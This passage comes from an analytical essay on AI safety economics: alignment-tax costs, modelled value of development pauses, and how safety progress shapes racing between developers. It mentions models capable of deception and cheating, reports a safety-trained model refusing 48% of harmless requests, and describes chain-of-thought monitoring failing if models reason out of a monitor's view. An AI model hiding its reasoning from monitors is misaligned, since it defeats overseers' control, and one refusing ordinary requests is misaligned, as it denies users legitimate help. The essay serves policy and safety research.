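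In the first experiment, the safer model was much worse at reasoning, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable with this way of training. Rewriting the examples recovered about three quarters of the lost reasoning ability without any law or agreement, although it made the model slightly less safe.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a model safer with almost no loss of accuracy. The method compares the change that would make the model safer with the change that would improve its reasoning, then removes any part of the safety change that would damage reasoning. In a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the average safety score rose from 44% to 93%, while average accuracy on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. But in tests of excessive caution, the model refused 48%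 of harmless requests, up from 5% before the training. Extra training on harmless examples reduced this to 22%, which customers would still notice even if a reasoning test did not detect it.

Alignment can also make a product better. *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that GPT-4 is far more useful than the raw model OpenAI built it from. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic documents to a model's initial training data only marginally affected its general abilities, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques with a low tax. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

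Delay is harder to express as a percentage. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no particular incident forced Anthropic's six-week training delay. Six weeks is a small part of a years-long development programme, but it is nearly half of a three-month lead. In a close race, the delay could set a developer back far more than the extra compute for a filter would.

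Building models that people can understand from the inside is one of the more expensive approaches. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models with nearly all the connections set to zero. The parts that performed a simple task were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model, and researchers could trace some of them completely. But such models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of similar ability, well beyond the tenfold gap that Christiano doubted society could handle. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

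Developers could still use expensive methods sparingly. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the EA Forum, calculates that making 0.1% of a system's actions 100 times more expensive adds only about 10% to the total cost. Its examples of actions worth the expense include work on the next frontier model. This approach works only if developers know in advance which actions are dangerous, or arrange the work so that only a few actions can be dangerous.

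### If safety is all or nothing

These comparisons all assume that developers can make a system safer by spending more. The AI researcher David Krueger hates the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer can pay the tax and get an aligned system (*Sociotechnical AI safety*, 2023). If no known method works, however much developers spend, making those methods cheaper does not reduce the need for coordination.

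Suppose a method either works completely or fails completely, and research raises the chance that it works from 20% to 50%. The chance that the world needs strict coordination then falls from 80% to 50%. This reduces the expected need for coordination, but if the method fails, the world needs just as much as before, and a partial treaty would not be enough. Christiano does not think technical solutions are so clearly all or nothing, and the falling costs of filters and safety training support his view for the problems those methods address.

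The safety tax may also change as AI becomes more capable. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) contrasts problems that have a lasting cheap solution, such as errors in transmitted data, with problems that need continuing work, such as computer security. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for a typical technology to peak in the middle, when the technology is already dangerous and people are still working out how to make it safe. The height of that peak probably matters most for how hard coordination is. If safety never needs more than 0.1% of what developers spend on capabilities, coordination should be fairly easy, but if it ever needs 1,000 times as much, coordination would have to be very strong. A sudden or long peak makes coordination harder still. Low costs today therefore don't show that coordination will be unnecessary later.

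Partial progress on alignment can even increase the need for coordination. Krueger describes a "ditch of danger" between systems too badly aligned to be useful and systems that people can trust. A company has little reason to deploy a system that isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes profitable before it becomes trustworthy. Regulators then have more to prevent, because the company gets the profit from deploying it while everyone shares the risk.

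### If a cheap technique fails on stronger systems

Leike expected that developers would eventually be unable to align more capable models with the same techniques. People struggle to judge answers to very hard questions, so they would need help from AI systems, and the methods for doing this well were still in development. Most of the training results above come from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they are weak evidence about the cost of preventing a much more capable model from deceiving its developers.

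Some evidence also suggests that safety training can be superficial. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make a model refuse effectively, and suggest that the training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses the related hypothesis that some safety training changes how a model responds more than what it knows or how it reasons. The survey finds evidence compatible with this in some models, but not enough to conclude that safety is only a filter added at the end.

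Chain-of-thought monitoring is one useful technique that developers could lose. OpenAI found that it worked much better than looking only at a model's actions and answers, and that two large training runs had not materially weakened it. But *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes this safeguard to luck and lists several ways it could disappear. For instance, developers might build models that do more of their reasoning internally, where a monitor can't read it.

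If a technique failed in this way and its replacement were expensive, the gap in the enforcement example might go from 10% back to 40%. Inspectors would then have to catch 70% of violations instead of 10%. A government that had kept only enough inspectors for the cheap technique would have too few, and expanding the inspectorate could take longer than training the next model. Cutting enforcement every time safety becomes cheaper is therefore risky.

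### If developers cannot tell which methods are safe

Suppose a developer is willing to pay up to 5% more for safety and has two methods to choose from. One adds 2% to the cost of a project, passes every available test and works half the time. The other adds 20% and always works. The developer will choose the first and may believe it has done enough, even though the tax on actual safety is 20%. A law that only requires passing the tests won't change this choice, and regulators may find danger as hard to judge as developers do.

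Overconfidence has a similar effect in Jensen and colleagues' model, where developers can disagree about how much safety a given amount of work produces. Those who think safety is easy believe they need to do less to prevent a disaster. If one developer is confident enough that safety is trivial, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise its rival.

Finding out whether a safety method works takes a lot of time and effort. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists many questions that researchers would have to answer before anyone could be confident in monitoring a model's written reasoning. One is how to distinguish a model that needs to write out its reasoning from one that merely tends to. Krueger emphasises the time people need to understand results and make decisions. An organisation may take weeks to discuss what a system has done, while an AI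 system working without people could take its next step in milliseconds. As AI gets faster, keeping people involved slows the work more.

Cheaper techniques don't necessarily reduce these costs. Suppose that using a safe method adds 5% to the cost of a project, and showing that it worked adds another 35%. If researchers halve the cost of the method, the total added cost falls only from 40% to 37.5%. With the same penalty and willingness to pay as before, inspectors would still have to catch 65% of violations. A cheaper way to show that the method worked would help much more.

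## What a slowdown is worth without progress in safety research

If safe methods stay expensive or unproven, governments may want to slow AI development until researchers find better ones. A delay in which nobody learns anything only postpones the danger, as in the earlier example of a five-year ban. It can even increase the danger, because people spend the extra time exposed to existing systems.

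The economist Li Gan turned this argument into a mathematical model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model depends on many assumptions, but it shows which ones matter.

### How the model works

The model covers the takeoff period, which starts with AI that can do all the coding at an AI company and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months. During that time a company divides its compute among three uses:

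- Customers get 45% of the compute, which runs existing models for them.
- Capability research gets 50% and makes the models more powerful.
- Safety research gets 5% and produces knowledge that makes all later models less dangerous.

Compute doubles every six months, and four times as much compute makes capability research twice as fast. Better models also help with the research, making it ten times faster by the end. Together these effects make capability research 28 times as fast by the end of the 18 months (√8 × 10 ≈ 28), so half of the total gain in capability comes in the last three months.

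A catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan divides the danger into two kinds. State hazard comes from using a model that already exists. It is greater for more capable models and adds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. If a company takes twice as long to get from one level of capability to the next, it doubles the state hazard accumulated between them but leaves the step hazard unchanged, unless it learns something useful in the extra time.

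The hazard in any month is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, v is how fast capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time S rises by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), both kinds of hazard halve. The safety yield is the amount that a month of research adds to S. In Gan's main scenario, where knowledge never goes out of date, the yield is 0.086, so a month of research with the usual 5% of compute lowers all later hazard by 8.3%.

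The total hazard over the takeoff period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed, which corresponds to an H of 1.386.

### What a month of delay is worth

Suppose a company stops improving its models for a short time and then continues exactly as it would have done. For each month of the pause, H falls by

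m × A − w

Here m is the safety yield, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the model in use during the wait. At the start of the takeoff period, a month of delay reduces the hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. The hazard added by waiting, 0.00235, is small because the first model is not very dangerous. A 12-month pause lowers H to 0.511 and the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

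The table repeats the calculation for other yields. The risk at full speed stays at 75%, so only the value of the extra time changes.

| Later hazard removed by a month of research | Risk after a 12-month pause | Change in risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | +0.7 |
| 2.1% | 66.6% | −8.4 |
| 4.2% | 57.2% | −17.8 |
| 8.3% | 40% | −35 |
| 15.8% | 17.1% | −57.9 |

Delay and productive safety research are therefore complements as long as full-speed development remains dangerous. If research were productive enough to make full-speed development safe too, delay would prevent little further harm, and the two would become substitutes.

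If the yield is zero, this kind of pause only adds exposure. A long slowdown can be worse than a pause at the start, because it also keeps later, more dangerous models in use for longer. Half of the hazard at full speed is state hazard, so taking twice as long at every level without learning anything would raise H from 1.386 to 2.079 and the risk from 75% to 87.5%. In Gan's scenario, holding capability research to 7.7% of compute stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, while requiring companies to do AI research with much older models raises it by 16.8 points, since most of that delay comes late, when the models in use are most dangerous.

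A month's pause also becomes less valuable as development proceeds. At the start, research has to remove only about 0.17% of later hazard per month to make up for the danger of waiting. By month 15.9 it has to remove 8.3%, which is all it is assumed to achieve, so any later pause would add to the risk. The requirement rises because less hazard is left to prevent and the model in use is far more dangerous.

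### How much learning a limit on risk requires

A government might want to promise both that the hazard will stay below some limit and that development won't be delayed for too long. In Gan's example, the limit for three frontier companies together is a hazard of 4.9% a month, or about 1.6% each. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival could catch up in that time. The minimum yield needed to keep both promises follows in a few steps:

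1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, a rate at which a catastrophe would take about 11 days on average. This is about 57 times the limit.
2. Cutting the hazard by a factor of 57 means halving it about 5.8 times.
3. If all the company's compute goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months.
4. The research therefore takes at least 17.2 months.
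5. Development at full speed takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available. The yield must be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed value.

The research would take about 34 months at half the assumed yield and 69 months at a quarter. No rule would then make it possible to keep both promises, because slowing down or reordering the work does not produce the missing knowledge. Even giving safety research all the compute instead of 5% would make it only 2.7 times as fast, since half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns.

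The figure of 0.57 is a minimum, and a company that used all its compute for safety research for the whole period would never build the final model. Gan also describes a workable plan, in which the company does only safety research for 12 months and then develops its models at the original pace. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety. The company can keep both promises under this plan if the yield is at least 0.69 of the assumed value, and at that yield the remaining risk is 8%. But customers would get no service during the 30-month takeoff period. If the government could be sure of the full assumed yield, it could use a much milder version that also leaves a risk of 8%, and customers would lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service.

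A government that promises both low risk and a short delay is therefore relying on a minimum safety yield, perhaps without realising it. Evidence about the yield would be valuable even if it made no system safer, because it would show which promises the government can keep.

### More research or more time

Developers could also do more safety research without delaying anything. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same model to study taking the extra compute from customers. In that model, giving safety research 14.8% of compute throughout the takeoff instead of 5% lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. Spending more of this compute early lowers the risk further, to 51%, because early knowledge protects against more of the hazard to come. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received during the takeoff, equivalent to about two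 months of service.

The table compares this with three ways of using a one-year pause at the start, after which development continues at its original pace.

| Policy | Delay | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% |
| More compute for safety research, mostly early | None | 51% |
| Pause with all compute serving customers | 12 months | 57% |
| Pause with safety research at its usual 5% | 12 months | 40% |
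| Pause with capability research's compute moved to safety | 12 months | 15% |

More safety research without any delay lowers the risk by 24 percentage points, about two thirds of the 35-point reduction from a pause with the usual amount of research. It also lowers the risk slightly more than a year's pause in which nobody devotes compute to safety. That pause still helps because developers continue to learn from the models already in use.

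A company could also take the extra safety compute from capability research, which slows development. This gives safety research more time but prolongs exposure to each model. Gan finds that this reduces the hazard more than taking the same amount of compute from customers, but only if the yield of safety research is above about 16% of the assumed value.

The 75% and 40% are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues gave them "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Their 40% was for a system in which outside assessors limit how much risk each company may take, while keeping ahead of China. Gan reads it as the result of a 12-month pause and chooses the yield that produces it. The model assumes that a year's pause would lower the risk to 40%, so it can't be evidence for that. The 51% is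 calculated, but it depends on the same assumption. If the risk at full speed is 25% and a pause would lower it to 10%, extra research without delay lowers it to 14%, about three quarters of the reduction from a pause.

### What people believe about the yield

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. People who disagree about whether to slow down disagree partly about the size of this effect.

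Amodei's view of the 2023 proposals implies that the yield was close to zero then and is high now. He compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models were incapable of serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Current models can do all three, so researchers can observe the failures they want to prevent. Researchers plausibly have far more to study now, but observing more failures is different from knowing how to prevent them in stronger systems, and only prevention counts towards the yield.

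Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown, does not think that researchers are just a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. This may sound like a much lower estimate of the yield, but part of the disagreement could be about how much risk is acceptable. With Gan's assumed yield and the usual 5% of compute for safety research, the formula gives the following results for a pause at the start of the takeoff period:

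| Length of pause | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 12 months | 40% |
| 24 months | 18% |
| 33 months | 10% |
| 47 months | 5% |

So the same yield can support both Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk and the claim that two years would be far from enough. Halving the yield would raise the time needed to reach a 10% risk from 33 months to 76. Moving compute from capability research to safety research would cut the time needed to reach 5% from 47 months to about 19. If Lifland is right that many years are necessary, research is probably less productive than Gan assumes, or people should insist on a risk well below 5%.

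These calculations also assume, optimistically, that each month of research removes the same share of the remaining hazard. If researchers solve the easy problems first, later months will achieve less, and the longer pauses will leave more risk than the table shows.

Anthropic's training delay in November was meant to give the company time to improve the alignment of its next model and the security of its model weights (the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it), according to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes. Other research continued, and Lifland estimates that the six-week delay put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. So if the delay makes Anthropic's models safer, it will be mainly because of the extra safety work.

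### Why faster safety research can mean a shorter delay

More productive research makes a pause of a given length more valuable, but it doesn't necessarily justify a longer one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without it, and about 1,400 if it arrives safely and cures ageing. Waiting lowers the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, but some people die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

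A simplified version of his calculation shows how the best length of delay depends on the speed of safety research. If people can expect to live 40 more years, about 2.5% of them die each year. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of surviving the launch by more than about 2.5% of its current value. If the risk of a fatal launch is initially 20%, the chance of survival is 80%, so the first year of waiting must raise it by more than about 2 percentage points.

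| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay, in whole years | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 30% | 3 years | 7% |
| 90% | 1 year | 2% |

When research removes 30% of the remaining risk each year, a fourth year would raise the chance of survival only from 93.1% to 95.2%, which is too little to justify the wait. When it removes 90%, nearly all the benefit comes in the first year. When it removes only 5%, the deaths during a delay outweigh the added safety. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his full model, where the longest delays are best when progress is fairly slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for. If the initial risk is extremely high and research achieves almost nothing, the best choice is never to launch.

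The conclusion that one should hurry when research is slow comes from counting only the lives of existing people. Bostrom notes that someone who also counts future generations may favour very long delays, because extinction would prevent them from existing. He leaves that perspective for later work, and advises readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* not to fixate on the specific numbers. The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would extend life to 1,400 years. If superintelligence did little for health, people would lose less by waiting.

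Bostrom also considers the case where tests provide evidence about how dangerous a system is. The best plan is then to wait longer if the system keeps failing and launch sooner if it keeps passing, so nobody can set the length of the pause in advance. This plan only works if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Opponents of the pause proposed in 2023 argued that it would make safety research worse. Researchers improve their methods by testing them on models, and they learn little about powerful systems from experiments on weak ones. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had no general-purpose model to test, so they relied on theory and small demonstrations. The opponents think most of that work failed and that a pause would return the field to similar conditions.

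How strong this objection is depends on when the pause happens. It was strong when GPT-4 was the best model available, and Amodei agrees that it applied then. During a pause today, researchers could still use existing models to study agents that cheat or attack other systems. But if the most dangerous behaviour appears only in stronger systems, research on current ones will eventually become less useful.

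Some people conclude that developers should save any slowdown for the last stages of AI development. Lifland and colleagues care most about slowing down late in the takeoff period, when moving too fast is riskiest and more capable AI can help with alignment and governance. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, gives similar advice if a global pause proves impossible. He says companies that take alignment seriously should agree to slow down just before they reach superintelligence, using up their lead over less careful rivals to do research with the most advanced systems. He calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one in that situation.

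Bostrom expects safety research to progress very rapidly for some weeks or months once researchers have an actual AGI to work on, then fast for about a year. After that, he expects the rate to fall to roughly what it was before AGI, and finally to become very slow. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it.

In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, the best time to pause is at the start. The pause lasts 12 months and moves compute from capability research to safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests how the best time changes if stronger models make research more productive, or if some knowledge stops being useful as models change.

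| Safety yield at the end of takeoff | Knowledge that stays useful throughout takeoff | Best month to start the pause | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 27% |

Waiting for better models is clearly worthwhile only when both changes happen together. Even then, starting the pause at month 9.2 instead of month 0 lowers the risk by only about 3 percentage points. The risk depends much more on whether knowledge from earlier models stays useful, since losing half of it doubles the remaining risk. Testing whether alignment methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next would therefore help in choosing between an early and a late pause.

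The two models also differ in how dangerous a late pause is. In Gan's, people keep using the current AI system during the pause, so a late pause exposes them to a very dangerous system. In Bostrom's, the developer has not yet released AGI at scale, and the main harm from waiting is that people die of other causes. A late pause is therefore more attractive if developers can study a dangerous system without letting it act in the outside world. If they can't contain it, they may lose control before the research has helped.

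### What builds up during a pause

Chips and algorithms may keep improving while companies hold back their most capable models. When the pause ends, developers could use all these improvements at once and advance faster than if they had never paused. Bostrom lists this "overhang" among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that people would have had no chance to adapt to the systems in between. Lifland and colleagues similarly worry that international agreements could leave a lot of compute unused and lead to a very fast takeoff if they collapsed. They therefore propose "mutually assured compute destruction", though they consider this less important for a slowdown within one country.

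Supporters of a pause reply that it could also cover chips and algorithms. That would reduce the build-up but require much more control, because many other industries use the same hardware and researchers can work on algorithms without a large data centre.

Gan's model contains an exception to the rule that delay is useless without learning, because extra compute can sometimes reduce the danger. Suppose a company pauses for the first 12 months, learns nothing about safety, and then uses its larger stock of compute to catch up. Waiting adds 0.028 to the total hazard, but passing through the later, more dangerous levels faster removes 0.201, so the risk falls from 75% to about 70%. A pause that starts after month 12.8 doesn't reduce the risk, because the AI model in use is already too dangerous by then.

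The exception also depends on how speed affects risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that advancing twice as fast doubles the step hazard per month, so the total step hazard for a given gain in capability stays the same. If developers in a hurry test their models less carefully, the monthly hazard could more than double. Catching up quickly might then add more risk than it removes, as people who worry about an overhang expect.

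A company could instead develop at its original pace and use the extra compute for safety research, as in the 12-month plan described earlier. The same build-up would then lower the risk. Competition would make this hard for a company to do alone, so rules about the pace of development after the pause may matter as much as the pause itself.

How much compute would build up during a pause is also uncertain. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, opposes a pause because it would probably end the current investment boom and be difficult to reverse. Only the gradual improvement of chips would then continue. If this is right, the overhang would be smaller, but safety research would also have less new compute. Gan points out that one frontier company buys most of its compute under commitments lasting several years. Such commitments could keep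 the stock of compute growing through a one-year pause, but probably not through a ten-year one.

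## How progress in safety changes the incentive to race

The calculations above assume that one company or government sets the pace of AI development. In practice, rival developers each choose their own pace, and a better safety technique may change their choices. They may become more cautious if the technique makes caution easier, but they may also take more risks if it makes recklessness less dangerous, which would undo part of the benefit.

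### When caution costs less speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids a disaster with probability s. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

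Suppose there are n teams, and all they know about anyone's capability, including their own, is that it lies between 0 and μ. If one team lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning is worth e × s more than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

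e × s / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With three teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one third, so the risk of disaster is 67%.

When μ is high, skill matters much more than skimping on precautions. A technique that halves the speed teams lose to precautions has the same effect as doubling μ. Teams in this model take more precautions when precautions slow them down less, so in the example each team would double its safety level to two thirds, and the risk would fall to 33%.

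*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added a form of coordination to the model. Companies pledge to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, and the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. The winner then keeps less, so losing the race matters less, and the pledge works like a reduction in enmity. If companies value the donated money as much as their own, pledging half of these profits halves the enmity. The table applies this to three teams with an initial enmity of 1.

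| μ (higher means cheaper safety) | Risk without the pledge | Risk with the pledge | Reduction, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 67% | 17 |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 33 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| 2 | 33% | 0% | 33 |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The pledge achieves little when precautions are very costly, because teams abandon most of them anyway. It also achieves nothing once safety is cheap enough that teams choose full safety without it. Technical progress and coordination are therefore complements in the upper part of the table and substitutes in the lower part, as in the earlier example of a law with a fixed chance of detection.

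Some safety work can increase risk in this model. Developers learn from evaluations how capable their own and other people's systems are, and Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when nobody knows this. With a μ of 1.5 and the pledge in force, the risk is zero if no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, and 40% if they all know each other's, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

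### When safety makes risky systems more attractive

A technique can also make the most powerful system less dangerous without reducing the sacrifice that caution requires. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models this case. Two states compete to deploy a new technology, such as an AI weapon, and one knows more about it than the other. In each round, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Waiting gives it a chance to learn more, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without danger.

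Research that makes the most capable version safer has two effects. Each deployment is less likely to cause a disaster, but states that used to wait may now deploy. Stafford and colleagues call the second effect risk compensation. In their example with low enmity, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing one. Working through the rounds with their other parameter values gives these overall risks:

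| Chance that the most capable version causes a disaster | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, and deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up | 3.7% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; both deploy the most capable version if the laggard catches up | 9.4% |
| 15% | Both deploy the most capable version they can | 16% |
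| 6% | Both deploy the most capable version they can | 6.4% |

Making the technology about four times safer, by cutting its risk from 25% to 6%, increases the overall danger to the world. Once both states are deploying everything they can, further safety improvements reduce the danger. States reach that point sooner when enmity is high, because hostile states will deploy even a fairly dangerous technology. Safety research is therefore most likely to increase the danger when rivals are on tolerable terms and have been limiting deployment.

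Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes keep modest safety results to themselves until they can reduce the danger substantially. They also suggest making a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states prefer it. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which states have been reluctant to field but might field too early after a partial safety advance. The argument assumes that states can judge the danger correctly. If they wrongly thought the most capable version was safe, they would deploy it anyway, and making it safer would help.

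The same thing can happen when developers choose how far to develop a technology instead of whether to deploy it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose profits rise with their own progress and fall with their rival's. The danger comes from developing the technology and ends when both stop. If each company knows that the other is rational and sees immediately when it stops, both stop by the point where the hazard of going further equals the proportional gain in profit.

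Suppose each step of progress raises a company's profit by 10%, while the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point per step. The companies stop after ten steps, by which point the chance that they have caused a disaster is 39%. If research halves the hazard at every level, they stop after twenty steps, and the chance rises to 63%. They more than cancel the safety gain because the twentieth step still raises profit by 10%. If later steps raised profit by less, the companies would stop earlier and cancel less of the gain.

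### A safety threshold that keeps moving

Safety research may also extend the range of systems that people can build safely. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this as a safety threshold that advances at a constant speed, g. Two companies each choose how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and g lies between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The model resembles Carlsmith's picture of a capability frontier and a safety range, but adds the companies' incentives.

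When both companies start level at the threshold, they can pace, which means moving forward at speed g together and staying safe, or they can race at full speed. Whether pacing pays depends on five quantities:

- α is the rate at which a company's profit grows when it advances at full speed.
- β is the rate at which its profit shrinks when its rival does the same, and is smaller than α.
- r is the rate at which the company discounts future profit.
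- λ is the hazard above the threshold, which for now is the same at any distance.
- g is the speed of the threshold.

If both pace, profits grow at g(α − β) without any danger. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard reduces their expected value at rate λ. A stream of profit that starts at 1, grows at one rate and is discounted at a higher one is worth 1 divided by the difference, so:

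- value of pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- value of racing = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger than the other. Cancelling r and rearranging gives

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both companies give up by pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that growth, lasting joint restraint can't be an equilibrium, because either company would do better by racing. If the hazard is larger, both companies prefer to pace together, but each will do so only if it expects the other to.

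A company has less reason to slow down if its rival will race regardless. It would give up its own growth, (1 − g)α, while its rival's progress kept lowering its profit. It will therefore slow down only if it is ahead and the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. If it isn't ahead, its rival determines the danger to both companies. When the hazard is below (1 − g)α, racing is also an equilibrium. The table assumes that full-speed progress raises a company's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%.

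| Speed of the safety threshold (g) | Smallest hazard at which joint pacing is an equilibrium | Largest hazard at which racing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.5% a year | 15% a year |
| 0.5 | 5% a year | 10% a year |
| 0.75 | 2.5% a year | 5% a year |
| 0.9 | 1% a year | 2% a year |

With a hazard of 6% a year, racing is the only equilibrium when g is 0.25. At 0.5 the companies may race or pace, depending on what they expect of each other, as in the stag hunt described earlier. At 0.75 racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety progress favours pacing because the companies give up less growth by staying behind the threshold.

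That last step, where racing disappears, depends on the hazard jumping to its full value as soon as a company crosses the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that starts at zero and rises in proportion to the company's distance beyond the threshold. As g approaches 1, a racing company pulls ahead of the threshold more slowly, so racing becomes safer while pacing becomes cheaper. With the profit rates above and a discount rate of 15%, racing stays an equilibrium at every g below 1 if the hazard rises by less than one percentage point for each year of full-speed progress beyond the threshold. The companies could then remain stuck in a race that both would prefer to avoid, even if safety research advanced almost as fast as they can.

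Even with a constant hazard, racing disappears only if companies can see each other's progress immediately. Suppose a company's new models become visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys them, some time after building them. Then, if two companies start level and both plan to race, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, so racing remains an equilibrium at any hazard. The delay can also prevent pacing, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. Outside evaluators who follow a company's internal progress, as in the first step of Amodei's plan, would shorten the delay before rivals see that progress.

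Public statements fit the case in which companies could either race or pace. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard. These statements don't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what it would do.

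Reducing the hazard above the threshold can encourage racing, which is the opposite of the effect of moving the threshold faster. At a g of 0.5 and a hazard of 6%, the companies can pace indefinitely without a disaster. If research halves that hazard to 3%, lasting pacing is no longer an equilibrium, and racing gives a 45% chance of a disaster within 20 years. The risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe therefore also occurs here, provided that the technique makes crossing the threshold less dangerous rather than moving the threshold itself.

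### Racing for a commercial prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion about faster safety research. It puts three competing companies into the takeoff model described earlier. Each chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If they survive, one wins a prize for commercial leadership, and a company that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's chance of winning.

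One month's delay reduces a company's expected value by 0.25% through discounting and by 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize. The company counts only its own third of the benefit from reduced hazard, so it accepts the delay only if this lowers the total hazard, H, by about 0.083 (three times 2.75%) or more. If a rule bound all three companies, their odds of winning would stay the same and the whole benefit would count, so a month's delay would be worth accepting if it lowered H by as little as 0.0025.

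Gan set the importance of a head start in the model so that racing companies spend 50% of their compute on capability research, which gives a takeoff of 18 months and a 75% risk. If all the companies followed the rule that maximises their joint value, they would cut this share to 0.06%, which would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. If foreign competition limits the delay to 12 months, the best common rule still leaves a risk of 47%.

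Requiring more safety work without limiting speed reduces risk much less than the full common rule. If every company had to spend 25% of its compute on safety research instead of 5%, and kept capability research at 50%, the risk would fall to about 46%. But companies would increase capability research to 75%, taking all the remaining compute from customers, and the risk would be 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. Gan applies this result to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

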